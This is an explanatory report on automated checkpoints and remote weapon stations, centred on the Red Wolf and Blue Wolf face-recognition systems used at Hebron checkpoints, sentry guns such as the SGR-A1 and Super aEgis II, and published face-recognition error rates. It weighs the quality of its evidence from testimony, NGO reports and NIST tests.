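# Automated checkpoints and remote weapon stations: what they do themselves and what soldiers still do

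## What are automated checkpoints and remote weapon stations, and where are they used?

An automated checkpoint is a crossing point where a machine does some or all of the work of checking identities or opening the gate. A remote weapon station is a camera-equipped mounted weapon that an operator aims and fires without standing at it. Both let an army guard a place while some of its soldiers are elsewhere. The Israeli army runs automated checkpoints in Hebron, a Palestinian city in the occupied West Bank, where cameras identify Palestinians by face, and in 2022 it mounted a remotely operated turret over one of them. Israel has also placed remotely fired guns along the fence around the Gaza Strip. South Korea developed an armed sentry, the SGR-A1, for its border with North Korea.

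Some remote weapon stations can automatically detect, track and potentially engage targets. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) calls these gun turrets "robotic sentry weapons", and its *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) lists only three models: Samsung's SGR-A1, the Israeli Sentry Tech, and the Super aEgis II from the South Korean firm Dodaam. Their distinguishing feature is a fire-control system, meaning sensors and software that track a target and calculate where to aim and when to fire. The Super aEgis II has a thermal camera, a colour camera and a laser range finder, and according to Dodaam it can pick out a human-sized target at 3 km in daylight and 2.2 km at night. SIPRI thought "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" was a more accurate name for these guns as armies then used them, because they searched for people automatically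 but handed over to a human operator once they had found someone.

Most remote weapon stations fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) uses the term only for systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. A turret whose operator picks the target and presses the trigger does not qualify, even if software keeps the barrel on the target, though it can qualify if someone changes its settings so that it selects and engages targets without the operator.

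### Finding out who someone is, and checking who they claim to be

Face recognition covers two tasks. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares a face with every face in a database to find out who the person is. It lets a soldier see a woman's name on a screen when she enters a turnstile, without her showing any papers. Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares a face with the single record of the person named on an ID card. An airport gate does this when it compares a traveller with the photograph in her passport. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction in its definitions, which are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

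Verification requires a person to cooperate by presenting a card, while identification requires only a camera and a database that already contains her face. Software can also add an unknown person's face to the database as she passes.

Identification becomes more prone to false matches as the database grows, but verification does not. Suppose the software mistakes one person for another once in 100,000 comparisons (a figure invented for illustration). A man carrying somebody else's card then gets through a verification gate about once in 100,000 tries. Identification against 33,000 records makes 33,000 comparisons for each face, and the chance that a person who is not in the database matches at least one entry is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^33,000, or about 28%. This formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is not quite true because relatives look alike. Engineers can reduce false matches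 by requiring a closer match, but this does not remove the effect of database size, and the software then fails to recognise more of the people who are in the database.

Neither task determines whether the person may pass; somebody has to attach a permission or a ban to the name. Red Wolf, the facial recognition system at checkpoints in Hebron, uses records that cover only Palestinians. It probably shares these records with Wolf Pack, the army's database on West Bank Palestinians.

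### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on weapons describe human control by where the human stands relative to a "loop" from sensor to shot. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot fire or bar a person from passing until a human approves that act. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody watches in real time.

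The Super aEgis II has offered all three as settings. In the first, the operator types a password to unlock the gun and then gives the command to shoot. In the second, the gun can shoot unless the supervising operator overrides it. In the third, it runs without supervision. Dodaam originally designed the gun to do everything by itself, including questioning and warning people through a speaker, and added the settings after prospective buyers worried about mistakes. SIPRI reports the company's claim that every customer chose the first setting, though customers can presumably change it.

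The same terms apply to a gate, but inaction has a different effect there. If a gun operator does nothing, nobody is shot, whereas a person inside a turnstile that is locked by default stays stuck until a soldier acts. A gate that opens only when a soldier presses a button may therefore look closely controlled by a human, yet it bars people without anyone having decided to. To put a human in the loop of a refusal, the gate would have to open unless a soldier chose to keep it shut.

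### The six steps of guarding a place

SIPRI divides a sentry gun's work into detection, identification and engagement. This is enough for describing a gun. It is too coarse for working out which soldiers a machine replaces, because "engagement" lumps the decision together with the shot and leaves out whoever has to walk over afterwards. Guarding a place takes six steps:

1. Detect a person. At a turnstile this is nearly free, since anyone who wants to cross has to walk into it. On a border it means watching long stretches of ground day and night, which is where a camera that never gets tired has the most to offer.
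2. Establish who it is. A checkpoint needs a name. The sentry guns in SIPRI's survey recognise people chiefly by heat and movement and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, although the SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender and the Super aEgis II can reportedly sense explosives under a coat.
3. Decide what to do. The choices include opening the gate, holding the person for questions, warning, and shooting. Somebody writes the rule in advance, and a soldier or a program applies it to the person who has turned up.
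4. Act at a distance. A machine can lock a turnstile, carry a voice over a loudspeaker, or fire tear gas or bullets.
5. Act in person. Searching a bag, detaining someone and making an arrest all need hands, and usually more than one pair.
6. Handle exceptions and repairs. The camera fails to recognise a resident, a child falls ill during a closure, a gun jams, a lens gets dirty.

Escalation means stepping up the response, such as from a warning to detention or from tear gas to live fire. It can happen anywhere from step 3 to step 5, and it matters who can order it and how quickly. A system can fully automate the first two steps and still leave every escalation to a person.

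### Hebron's H2 and the Korean border

A 1997 agreement split Hebron in two. The Palestinian Authority took over H1, and Israel kept full military control of H2, which includes the Old City and at least seven settlement enclaves in and around it. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), the most detailed account of face recognition there, puts the population of H2 at about 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers. Its summary gives the number of settlers as 850, and a footnote cites estimates from 700 to 1,000.

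Checkpoint 56 stands on Shuhada Street, once a main shopping street, at the line between H2 and the H1 market district of Bab al-Zawiyeh. It has two turnstiles, and Amnesty's researchers counted at least 24 cameras and other sensors on the outside. Palestinians have to use it, while settlers travel on other roads. ReliefWeb's *The soldiers at the checkpoint told me that I cannot leave*, an August 2020 account from the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, describes a closed zone behind the checkpoint with some 1,000 Palestinian residents and one small food shop. The supermarkets and pharmacies are 100 to 200 metres away through the checkpoint, or up to three kilometres by the way round.

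OCHA reports that in July 2020 a resident, Samer Zahdeh, needed to get insulin for his three-year-old son, and soldiers at Checkpoint 56 turned him back because of clashes on the far side. He went round by another checkpoint, but on the way home the soldiers refused him again. After half an hour's argument, one of them let the boy through to his mother, and Zahdeh walked the detour a second time. In terms of the six steps, a blanket order settled step 3 regardless of who he was, so nobody needed step 2. The only relief came at step 6, because there was a soldier to argue with.

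Orders of this kind are still common. OCHA's *Movement and Access in the West Bank* (2026) records 925 obstacles to Palestinian movement across the West Bank in December 2025, most of which have nothing to do with facial recognition. A photograph in OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Update #343* (2025) shows a checkpoint outside Shuhada Street that had been closed since 23 November 2025. In January 2026 Israeli forces put about 25,000 residents of H2 under curfew, according to OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Update #354*. CGTN (2026), citing OCHA's early reports, described heavy military traffic, snipers on rooftops and six closed internal roads. Soldiers are needed to enforce a curfew, and a facial recognition system has nobody to sort while it lasts.

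The Korean setting is emptier. The 1953 armistice created the demilitarized zone (DMZ), a strip between North and South Korea that runs for about 250 km across the peninsula. South Korean soldiers watch it from guard posts (GPs) inside the zone, mostly hilltop bunkers with small crews, and from general outposts (GOPs) along the fence at its southern edge. Visitors to a GP need permission from the United Nations Command, and there is no lawful civilian traffic at the fence.

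This changes what a machine has to be good at. A checkpoint must distinguish people who have a right to pass from people whom the army wants to stop. It checks the same residents every day, so even a small rate of wrong refusals affects them repeatedly. On the border, the army presumes that the people a gun faces are hostile, so the machine mostly needs to tell a human from a deer, not identify who the person is.

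The law follows a similar division. According to SIPRI's summary of the debate, some lawyers hold that a gun which cannot tell civilians from soldiers may never fire by itself. Others would allow it where force would be proportionate and one can reasonably assume that no civilians are present, such as in the DMZ. Nobody could make that argument about Shuhada Street. It is open to doubt even for the DMZ, because teaching a gun to recognise raised arms makes sense only if some of the people who approach it want to surrender. The Gaza fence falls between these cases, since there is a line that people may not cross but a large civilian population lives right behind it.

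### How good the evidence is

Inside accounts of the Hebron checkpoints come from soldiers. Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans, collects and cross-checks testimony from people who served in the occupied territories. Amnesty International based its description of Red Wolf on the testimony of one commander stationed in Hebron, which two other military witnesses independently corroborated. Three witnesses are few, but two residents also described soldiers identifying them before they had shown any papers. It therefore seems well established that the checkpoints identify people by face. It is much less certain how the software reaches a match and how closely it connects to the other databases. Amnesty claims only a "high likelihood" that Red Wolf and Wolf Pack are linked. The starting date is also unclear, because Amnesty presents Red Wolf as new in 2022 but cites testimony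 that it dates to 2020.

Amnesty's fieldwork was also limited. Its researchers interviewed 21 people in May and June 2022, seven of them in Hebron. For safety reasons, they did not attempt a full camera survey in Hebron, as they had in East Jerusalem. They chose not to approach Israeli officials during the research, and Amnesty had received no reply by publication to a letter it sent the Israeli state in April 2023. The research is part of a campaign to ban face identification, which is a reason to separate Amnesty's observations from its legal conclusions, though not to doubt the interviews.

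In an instructional video, the Israeli army has acknowledged Blue Wolf, a phone app that soldiers use to photograph Palestinians and look up their records. It had not officially confirmed using face recognition when Amnesty published its report. The army has praised Hebron's wider camera network on its website, and says it lets soldiers respond faster and at lower cost. The army has an obvious interest in praising a system it bought, and Amnesty gives no figures to test the claim.

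Much of the technical detail about the guns comes from their manufacturers. A 3 km range in a brochure is a sales claim, and it is little guide to how the gun performs in fog or undergrowth, or with a bored operator. Manufacturers also face buyers who want to hear how much the gun can do alone and critics who want to hear that it does nothing alone. These conflicting demands contributed to the long dispute over whether the SGR-A1 could fire without a human decision.

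Korean records are the worst, because South Korea has kept most of them secret. Even where the SGR-A1 stood is unclear. SIPRI reported in 2017 that the gun was already out of use and had never served in the DMZ, because the armistice forbids weapons there. That reasoning is weak, since both Koreas have kept armed guard posts inside the zone since the 1960s. SIPRI's footnotes also cite a 2010 story in the American military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* with a headline about machine-gun robots deployed on the DMZ. Some of this may be loose wording, as a headline writer could describe a gun at the southern fence, on the edge of the zone, as "on the DMZ". The number of guns the army installed is also unknown.

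## What happens when a Palestinian walks through a Hebron checkpoint?

The most detailed account of how a Palestinian passes through comes from a soldier who worked at one of these checkpoints and spoke to Breaking the Silence. Amnesty International dates his testimony to 2020 and places him in Hebron, though he does not name his checkpoint. The New Israel Fund, a charity that supports Breaking the Silence, published another translation of the interview in May 2023. The two translations agree on almost every step, but they are one witness's account.

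### From the cameras to the button

A person walking through the checkpoint passes about ten cameras, or 10 to 15 according to the New Israel Fund. The cameras photograph his face before he reaches the soldier, and the software searches for a match. If it finds one, the soldier's computer displays the face and a colour. For someone who crosses often, the screen can show green before he has taken out his ID card.

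If the software does not recognise the face, the soldier takes the person's identity card and types in its number, and Red Wolf shows a colour in the same way. This is an ordinary database search rather than one-to-many identification, which happens only when the software searches by face. The soldier can then link the new photograph to the number so that the software recognises the person on a later visit.

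When a man's face comes up green, the soldier still carries out a security check and then presses a button to release the turnstile. If the man walks straight past the soldier, he gets stuck at the turnstile and has to come back for his check. The soldier spoke of giving people whatever check he wanted, which suggests he had some say in how thorough it was.

He also said that face recognition made the process shorter for Palestinians "in theory". His caution seems right, because the cameras only save the time spent handling a card and typing a number. The search takes as long as before, and somebody still has to be there to do it. Of the six steps of guarding a place, Red Wolf detects the person and, if he is a regular, identifies him. It then displays a decision that other people entered earlier. The soldier does the search and works the gate.

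Residents' accounts, given about two years after the soldier's, fit this description. Safaa, a single mother who lives just past Checkpoint 56, told Amnesty International in May 2022 that soldiers tell her who she is without seeing any papers, because they have her "facial fingerprint". Her neighbour Hamad said that soldiers had recently identified him and let him through without asking for his card.

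Face recognition was in use at these checkpoints before Amnesty's fieldwork. Amnesty notes that the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem had observed it there by 2019. In 2021, The Washington Post reported that cameras at Hebron checkpoints helped soldiers identify Palestinians before they presented their cards, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. In 2023, Amnesty added the system's name, Red Wolf, and a description of how it worked.

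The army rebuilt Checkpoint 56 in 2019. B'Tselem says it has a screening room, an observation room and four turnstiles (Amnesty's researchers counted two), and that soldiers staff it around the clock. The army describes two other Hebron checkpoints, Abu a-Rish and Checkpoint 160, as crossing points with a "smart screening station". Border Police staff Abu a-Rish day and night, and soldiers do the same at Checkpoint 160. Eyad, who had lived in H2 for 13 years when he spoke to Amnesty, remembered a checkpoint the size of a container with two soldiers in it. A much bigger building with the new technology replaced it, but he did not say how many soldiers work there, so his account doesn't establish whether the cameras let the army use fewer soldiers.

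### Yellow, red and no papers

Yellow means the system does not recognize the person. The soldier then phones the District Coordination and Liaison office (DCL), which tells him what to do. The DCL is a regional unit of the Civil Administration, the military body that handles permits and other civilian matters for Palestinians. Red means the person is wanted for arrest. The soldier locks the turnstile (or the whole checkpoint, in the New Israel Fund's translation) and calls others to take the person away.

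His shifts were duller than those instructions suggest. Nearly everybody was green, and red never came up. He thought wanted men were not stupid enough to walk into the checkpoint when there were other ways through. He put yellow down to a computer bug and said he had never really had one. He turned back only people without an ID card, and he didn't need a colour or a phone call to do that.

This makes him a good witness on green and missing cards but a weaker one on everything else, because he knew what to do about yellow and red only from his orders. His account also leaves it unclear why a soldier would send a man away for not having his card if the cameras can identify him without it. Perhaps the software could not yet recognize these people's faces. Or perhaps soldiers kept applying the old rule that Palestinians must carry papers, and relaxed it for people they saw every day, as they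 seem to have done for Hamad.

Newspapers have explained the colours differently. In The Seattle Times' *Facial recognition powers ‘automated apartheid’ in Israel, report says*, the three colours guide soldiers on whether to let a person go, stop him for questioning or arrest him. That is closer to the colour code in Blue Wolf, the phone app. A first sergeant who served in Hebron in 2020 told Breaking the Silence that on the app yellow roughly meant detain and red meant arrest. Either the newspaper confused the two systems or different units learned different codes. If yellow means "unknown", a person stopped at the turnstile can hope that a phone call will add his missing details to the database, but if it means "detain", somebody has entered something against him.

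The meaning of red may also have changed. Issa Amro, a well-known Palestinian activist in Hebron, said during the Gaza war that soldiers know he is "red" before he reaches the checkpoint, and he took this to mean that they see him as a threat (TRT World, *Occupied West Bank Palestinians 'exhausted' by intense Israeli surveillance*). If red had still meant what it did to the soldier in 2020, soldiers should have arrested Amro each time he crossed. The army may have changed the code, or Amro may have been using the word loosely.

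### The phone chain and the apps that replaced it

Before the apps, soldiers who wanted to know whether a Palestinian could pass had to call their company's operations room. The company checked with the brigade, and the brigade checked with the DCL, a lieutenant who served in the Civil Administration in 2021 told Breaking the Silence. He said an answer took 20 to 30 minutes. His example was Gush Etzion Junction, north of Hebron, so the figure may not apply to a checkpoint inside the city.

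A former soldier on the staff of Breaking the Silence described a shorter chain to Amnesty International. He said a soldier would call a "war room", where an operator with access to Wolf Pack told the soldier whether the person could cross and whether to arrest them. This also often left people waiting for a very long time. If each check took half an hour, a patrol that checked one person at a time would check two an hour, and the lieutenant's version required work from people at three other desks.

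The army's Wolf Pack database holds people's names, addresses, photographs, family members, permits and number plates, and records whether each person is wanted by the authorities. TRT World's *Israel’s dystopian surveillance state targets Palestinians for ‘existing’*, which summarises the Washington Post's 2021 investigation, also lists education and a security rating, and says the profiles cover nearly every Palestinian in the West Bank. It describes Blue Wolf's database as a smaller version of Wolf Pack.

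With Blue Wolf, a soldier uses a phone to scan the barcode on a Palestinian's smartcard, or his face if he carries only an ordinary ID card. The phone then shows whether the Palestinian has permits or is under any restrictions, and nobody at the company, the brigade or the DCL has to do anything. This saves much more work than the camera at the turnstile, which only spares the soldier some typing.

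The lieutenant also described White Wolf, which is used for similar checks at the gates of settlements. Its users include Border Police at crossings and civilian security coordinators, settlers whom the Defence Ministry appoints to guard their own settlement. When a Palestinian labourer arrives, they look up whether he has a work permit and whether there is a restriction on him. The Week's *‘Facebook for Palestinians’*, citing the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, describes the system the same way. White Wolf therefore lets the army hand a routine check to people who are not soldiers.

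| System | Who uses it | How they look a person up | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf Pack | Operator in a war room | Details that a soldier gives over the phone | Whether he may cross, and whether to arrest him |
| Red Wolf | Soldier at a Hebron checkpoint | Face from the cameras, or typed ID number | Green, yellow or red |
| Blue Wolf | Soldier on patrol or at a road junction | Smartcard barcode, face or ID number | Permits and restrictions, sometimes with a prompt to detain or arrest |
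| White Wolf | Settlement security coordinators and Border Police | Not publicly described | Work permit and restrictions |

Faster answers can help the person soldiers have stopped. The lieutenant recalled a man who was walking from a supermarket at Gush Etzion Junction to a traffic circle to get a ride. A platoon commander aimed a weapon at him and shouted at him not to move. The officer did not have Blue Wolf with him, so he kept the man there while he waited for approval to let him go. A scan would have shortened that wait to seconds.

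But quick checks also make it practical to check many more people, whereas soldiers have to be selective when each check takes half an hour. The first sergeant in Hebron told Breaking the Silence that he stopped whomever he felt like, whether or not they looked suspicious. He said about four armed soldiers would be standing in front of the person, and the app replaced none of them. The app also "didn't work that well" at first. His unit once got a red result, took the man to its base and released him after two hours, which left the sergeant wondering what "arrest" meant.

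A scan can change an encounter abruptly. An activist with Youth Against Settlements, a Palestinian group in Hebron, told Amnesty International that a soldier had been talking with participants on a tour he was guiding in June 2022. He said the soldier scanned his face with a phone, then bound him with plastic handcuffs, took him into an abandoned house and threatened to kill him. The activist is the only source for this account, and he could not see what was on the phone. He believes that soldiers "see all the information" about him, but the lieutenant, who had worked with these systems, said that Blue Wolf gives only very basic details. A prompt to detain him, with no other information, would be enough to explain the change in the soldier's behaviour.

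Soldiers also use the app to prepare arrests. Another first sergeant, from the Nahal Brigade's 50th Battalion, told Breaking the Silence that before going to arrest a man in Hebron in 2020, his unit entered the man's name and ID number to see his photograph. If the man had never passed through a checkpoint or in front of a camera, there might be no photograph, and the soldiers would not know whom they were looking for. Checkpoint cameras can therefore contribute to arrests even if no wanted man is ever flagged red at a turnstile. The sergeant thought the army wanted Palestinians in its system so that it could control them, not to get them through checkpoints more easily.

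### Who sets a restriction, and what the soldier knows about it

Restrictions on a person's movement come from the Shin Bet (Israel's internal security service), the police, or the army's Operations Branch. According to the lieutenant, White Wolf shows which of the three imposed a restriction but not why, and Blue Wolf shows only that a restriction exists. Fuller records are in a Civil Administration system called "Resident Information" and a separate permit system, and only Civil Administration staff can see them.

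The soldier at the turnstile is therefore applying a decision whose reasons he does not know. If he sees a Shin Bet restriction, he cannot tell whether it rests on a serious suspicion, an old arrest or a clerical mistake. He can phone the liaison office, but the resident cannot correct a record that neither of them can read. By contrast, when a closure kept Samer Zahdeh from carrying insulin home in 2020, he could argue with the soldiers about it because everyone present understood it.

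Adel, a rights defender who used a pseudonym, said in the TRT World report that he glimpsed such a record at a checkpoint in Jerusalem, where the police run a separate camera network. Many pages of data appeared on a soldier's tablet, he said. The soldiers brought up an arrest from several years earlier, but the information they read out was out of date because a court had since cleared him. So some soldiers evidently see more than a colour.

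### Can the checkpoint refuse someone by itself?

Amnesty argues in its report that decisions about passage "could be carried out automatically, arbitrarily, or without room for negotiation". It bases this on five people's suspicion that face recognition governed their passage, with information reaching the soldiers automatically. But even if a screen automatically shows a soldier a colour, that does not mean the gate automatically keeps the person out.

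The report says that the system "may" deny entry to a person whose face it does not recognise, but Amnesty International's press release, *Israel using previously-unreported facial recognition system to 'automate apartheid' against Palestinians*, says that people without an entry "will be denied passage". The soldier's testimony contradicts the press release. If the system could not identify someone, his orders were to phone the liaison office. If it did not recognise a face but the man had his card, the soldier typed in the number and usually got a green.

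Amnesty's best evidence for refusals comes from Eyad, who said that soldiers can tell a resident that his name is not in the database and then keep him from his own house. In his account, a soldier still turns the resident away, and the refusal may not depend on face recognition. According to OCHA, from November 2015 only residents registered with the army could enter Tel Rumeida and Shuhada Street. Soldiers could therefore turn a man away because his name was missing from a list years before Red Wolf, and Eyad may have been describing the same rule enforced with a newer system.

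The turnstile itself gives Amnesty's claim more support, because it is locked by default and can hold a person without anyone deciding to. The soldier's testimony also doesn't rule out that the software locks the gate on a red result, because he never saw one. However, he described the locking as something the soldier does. He was talking about one checkpoint in about 2020, while Eyad was talking about 2022.

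The "without room for negotiation" half of the claim is more plausible. Two activists told Amnesty that residents used to count on soldiers who were bored or lenient, or who half recognised them, to wave them through. A soldier can't as easily be vague about who someone is when the name is on a screen in front of him. Amro told The Seattle Times in 2023 that the army had come to rely on the system so heavily that crossings stopped whenever it had technical problems. If he is right, soldiers were no longer willing to let people through on their own judgement, although the button still worked. This is one person's account, and he campaigns against the system.

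The evidence suggests that the system displays the colour automatically and a soldier refuses passage. If the soldier always follows the colour, though, he adds little to a decision that somebody else has already made. Testimony from a soldier who had handled a real red or yellow result would help to check this account, as would a wiring diagram of the turnstile.

The army has declined to say how the turnstile works. In 2023 it said that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations" while making significant efforts to limit the harm to Palestinians' routine. When journalists asked specifically about face recognition, it replied that it naturally could not discuss operational and intelligence capabilities, The Times of Israel reported.

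### Checkpoint 56 since October 2023

Hours after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army messaged Palestinians in H2 that they could no longer leave their homes. Soldiers forced people off the streets at gunpoint, according to the BBC's *Inside the West Bank district under harsh Israeli lockdown since Hamas attack*. The curfew covered 11 neighbourhoods and about 750 families. After two weeks, the army let them out for an hour in the morning and an hour in the evening on Sundays, Tuesdays and Thursdays. That came to six hours a week, according to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel's *Lift the Curfew Imposed on the Palestinian Residents of Hebron* (2024).

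Going out meant crossing a checkpoint, where meticulous body searches used up most of the hour people had. Many did not get back in time and had to stay out for a day or night until the checkpoint reopened, according to a B'Tselem statement in Global Ministries' *B'Tselem*. Searches were the slow part when so many people were trying to cross in so short a time, and a camera that identifies people before they reach the soldier does not make searches faster.

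The soldiers had also changed. MachsomWatch, a group of Israeli women who monitor checkpoints, reported that autumn that most of the soldiers posted near Amro's home lived in Hebron's Jewish neighbourhoods, mainly the settlement in Tel Rumeida, and that he knew them. Soldiers who live a few streets away may recognise him without software. They are also parties to the local conflict, so how much freedom they have at the turnstile matters more.

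By August 2024 the curfew had eased to the hours between 22:00 and 7:00, but most shops in H2 had closed on army orders, and the restrictions did not apply to the settlers, according to the UN human rights office (2024). ACRI petitioned Israel's Supreme Court in March 2025 on behalf of six residents. At a hearing that September, the state's lawyers said the army would not impose a curfew on H2, and the court recorded this in its decision, according to ACRI's *Remove Movement Restrictions Imposed on Hebron's Palestinian Residents*. The court left other restrictions under review, including a blocked route to a school. The army imposed the January 2026 curfew despite the state's assurance.

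Soldiers have repeatedly closed Checkpoint 56. *Occupation forces close al-Shuhada Street in Hebron, entrances to Nablus-area village* (2024), from the Palestinian news agency WAFA, reports that soldiers shut it in October 2024 and residents could not reach their homes. WAFA's *Israeli forces block a-Shuhada checkpoint in Hebron* (2025) reports another closure a year later, during Jewish holidays. In December 2025, a B'Tselem activist told WAFA that soldiers had blocked the checkpoint every day for two weeks just as schools let out (*Israeli forces close Shuhada Street in Hebron as students leave school*, 2025). WAFA belongs to the Palestinian Authority and its language is partisan, but B'Tselem's description of the checkpoint also mentions closures on Israeli holidays.

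WAFA and ACRI describe closed gates and curfews but not what soldiers see on their screens, so it is unclear whether the 2020 procedure still applies on days when people can cross. The army was still matching faces at checkpoints in early 2024, when it uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre and used Amazon's software to compare them with images from temporary checkpoints in Gaza. *以軍被揭監控350萬巴人 加薩檢查站拍照 用亞馬遜AI人臉識別*, an article in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, summarises the Guardian investigation that reported this. The investigation does not show that Hebron's checkpoints use the same software.

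Checkpoints in the rest of the West Bank still need soldiers. OCHA documented about 3,500 incidents between October 2023 and April 2025 in which Israeli forces restricted Palestinians' access. In about three quarters of them, soldiers staffed a part-time checkpoint or set up a mobile one to check vehicles and ID cards. H2 already had many checkpoints before the war. OCHA's *West Bank Access Restrictions* (2023), a map from September of that year, shows 28 full checkpoints and four partial ones there.

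In October 2026 two Palestinian gunmen opened fire on a checkpoint at Hebron's northern exit, killing two soldiers and wounding three before troops shot them dead. The army searched houses and closed neighbourhoods. Six days later, some 5,000 people were still out of their homes or unable to leave them, according to municipal figures in The Times of Israel's *Hebron municipality*. Cars could not get through any gate into or out of the city. Arab News' *Israel imposes closures across a West Bank city after attacks* describes a mother who could not drive her 11-year-old daughter to a cancer-related appointment. The girl crossed a gate on foot and took a shared taxi from the other side.

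The army more recently said its checkpoints are "dynamic" and follow a "situational assessment", according to The World's *Palestinians in the West Bank struggle to get around more and more checkpoints* (2026). Mohammed AlBaw, who commutes between Beit Jala and Halhul, just outside Hebron, passes at least three checkpoints each way. He plans the trip with a phone app on which other travellers mark each one green for open or red for closed. On the afternoon The World's reporter met him, every gate on his way home was marked red.

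## How often is the face system wrong, and do soldiers overrule it?

No accuracy figures for Red Wolf are public, so outsiders have to rely on soldiers' accounts of how they fill its database and on tests of other face recognition software. Those tests measure only how often software confuses two faces, not how often the records are wrong. A soldier can attach a photograph to the wrong person's ID number. The software can also recognise a man correctly but bring up an out-of-date record, as seems to have happened to Adel in Jerusalem.

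### How soldiers fill the database

Checkpoint cameras photograph everyone who passes, but soldiers have to link the photographs to ID numbers, which they call a "match". The soldier who described Red Wolf to Breaking the Silence said he could also do this afterwards. Soldiers keep matching a resident's photographs until the software recognises the face.

He described this as teaching the system, and Amnesty International writes that soldiers train the algorithm. Face recognition software reduces each photograph to a set of numbers, called a template, and scores how alike two templates are (Grother, 2026, *Face Recognition*). With each match, soldiers are probably just giving the software another labelled template to compare faces with, which doesn't require changing the software itself. Amnesty also says that Red Wolf adds any new face that passes a connected camera, which fits with this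 if the software saves the face and a soldier supplies the name later.

The soldier's battalion held a competition for who could enter the most new names. The first sergeant from the Nahal Brigade's 50th Battalion told Breaking the Silence that his patrols in 2020 had a target of ten faces to collect with Blue Wolf. He would greet a man, ask for his ID card, enter it in the app, and photograph the card and then the man. The other first sergeant who served in Hebron that year told the group that officers asked for "at least twenty matches" before a guard shift.

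The app also ranked units by how many faces they had captured, according to two soldiers' testimonies cited by Amnesty International. The top score was apparently above 1,000 a week, and commanders gave prizes to the highest-ranked battalion. At ten faces per patrol, a unit would need about 14 patrols a day to reach 1,000 in a week.

The Nahal sergeant chose to photograph young men, and left alone the man working in a shop and the old woman sitting outside her house. His unit photographed women's ID cards but not their faces, so women's faces presumably enter the database mostly at checkpoints. Nobody ever refused him, and he assumed people understood that they couldn't. The other sergeant did encounter refusals, and said an assertive squad commander would take the photograph anyway, while a less assertive one might give in.

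Under a target of this kind, wrong matches count as much as correct ones. A soldier who needs twenty before his shift ends has little reason to retake a blurred photograph, and none of these soldiers mentions anybody checking the entries. A typing mistake could be hard to spot later, because if a soldier enters Ahmad's number under Khalil's face, even good software will identify Khalil as Ahmad every time he comes through.

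Mislabelled photographs are a problem even in official test data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from around the world. Grother, who works there, says some apparent false matches in NIST's collection of police mugshots occur because the same person appears under two ID numbers.

Amnesty describes a September 2021 video, filmed by B'Tselem, in which soldiers made a family line up outside their home and photographed them, including the children. Photographs of children go out of date quickly. Grother lists children, long-term ageing, injuries and very poor images among the main causes of the errors that remain in good software.

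### What the best software gets wrong

One-to-many software can miss someone who is in the database, which NIST counts as a false negative, or return somebody else's record, which is a false positive. A stricter setting produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so either rate means little without the other.

In NIST's July 2024 results, software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found when false positives were held to 0.1% of searches, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

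In NIST's March 2025 update, software from the company Keyless searched 1.6 million mugshots for people photographed by webcam. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that the software placed 11th and ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches, or all but seven in 10,000. But the test set no minimum similarity, so every search returned a candidate. A checkpoint that ran its software this way would match everyone it scanned to a name, including people who weren't in its database.

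These results have not changed dramatically since. Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N* reports that most of the leading entries in NIST's February 2026 update were the same as at the end of 2025, and that the best in several categories dated from late 2024. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claims a larger improvement, with its newest software making over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors in NIST's tests at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions. That is a reasonable round number for good software working with decent photographs.

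### Why a checkpoint camera may do worse

Face recognition works within what Grother calls a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable poses, lighting and image quality. In his illustration, the head is turned or nodded no more than five degrees from straight ahead and tilted no more than eight. Low resolution produces false positives because faces reduced to a few pixels look alike. A turned head raises both false positives and false negatives. People walking towards a turnstile look at their phones, wear scarves and hats, and arrive at night or with the sun behind them.

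The best software now handles much of this. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people's photographs and had ten algorithms search for him using later pictures. They found him from several pictures taken at steep angles, including one in full profile. But strong results on one man's photographs don't establish an error rate. In the talk *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025), a scientist at the software company ROC, reported that several algorithms were about 95% accurate at matching side views to frontal mugshots among 1.6 million people. That is one failure in 20, about 70 times the rate in the webcam test. The two tests differ in other ways too, so this gives only a rough idea of how much the angle can raise the error rate.

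Old software is another risk. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them with great confidence, but two from 2014 failed. Red Wolf was running by 2020, and it is unclear how often the army updates its face recognition tools. Amnesty could not establish with certainty which companies supply them.

The database may also make matching harder because it contains only Palestinians. Grother charted how often one algorithm falsely matched men aged 20 to 35 in one-to-one comparisons. Pairs of men born in Poland falsely matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs born in Iraq about once in 6,000. When one man was born in Poland and the other in Nigeria, the rate was about once in a million or less. The chart has no Palestinians, and other algorithms will give different numbers. Still, a database of one population,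 with many brothers and cousins, gives software fewer easy comparisons between people who look nothing alike than a mixed database does.

Some conditions at Hebron's checkpoints also make face recognition easier. The turnstile keeps a person in place in front of the cameras, and about ten cameras give the software several chances to get a good picture. Most people who cross are regulars whose recent photographs come from the same cameras, so Red Wolf may identify a resident who crosses every morning very accurately. Errors are more likely with a visitor whom the army has photographed only once, in a hurry, on a phone, or has never photographed.

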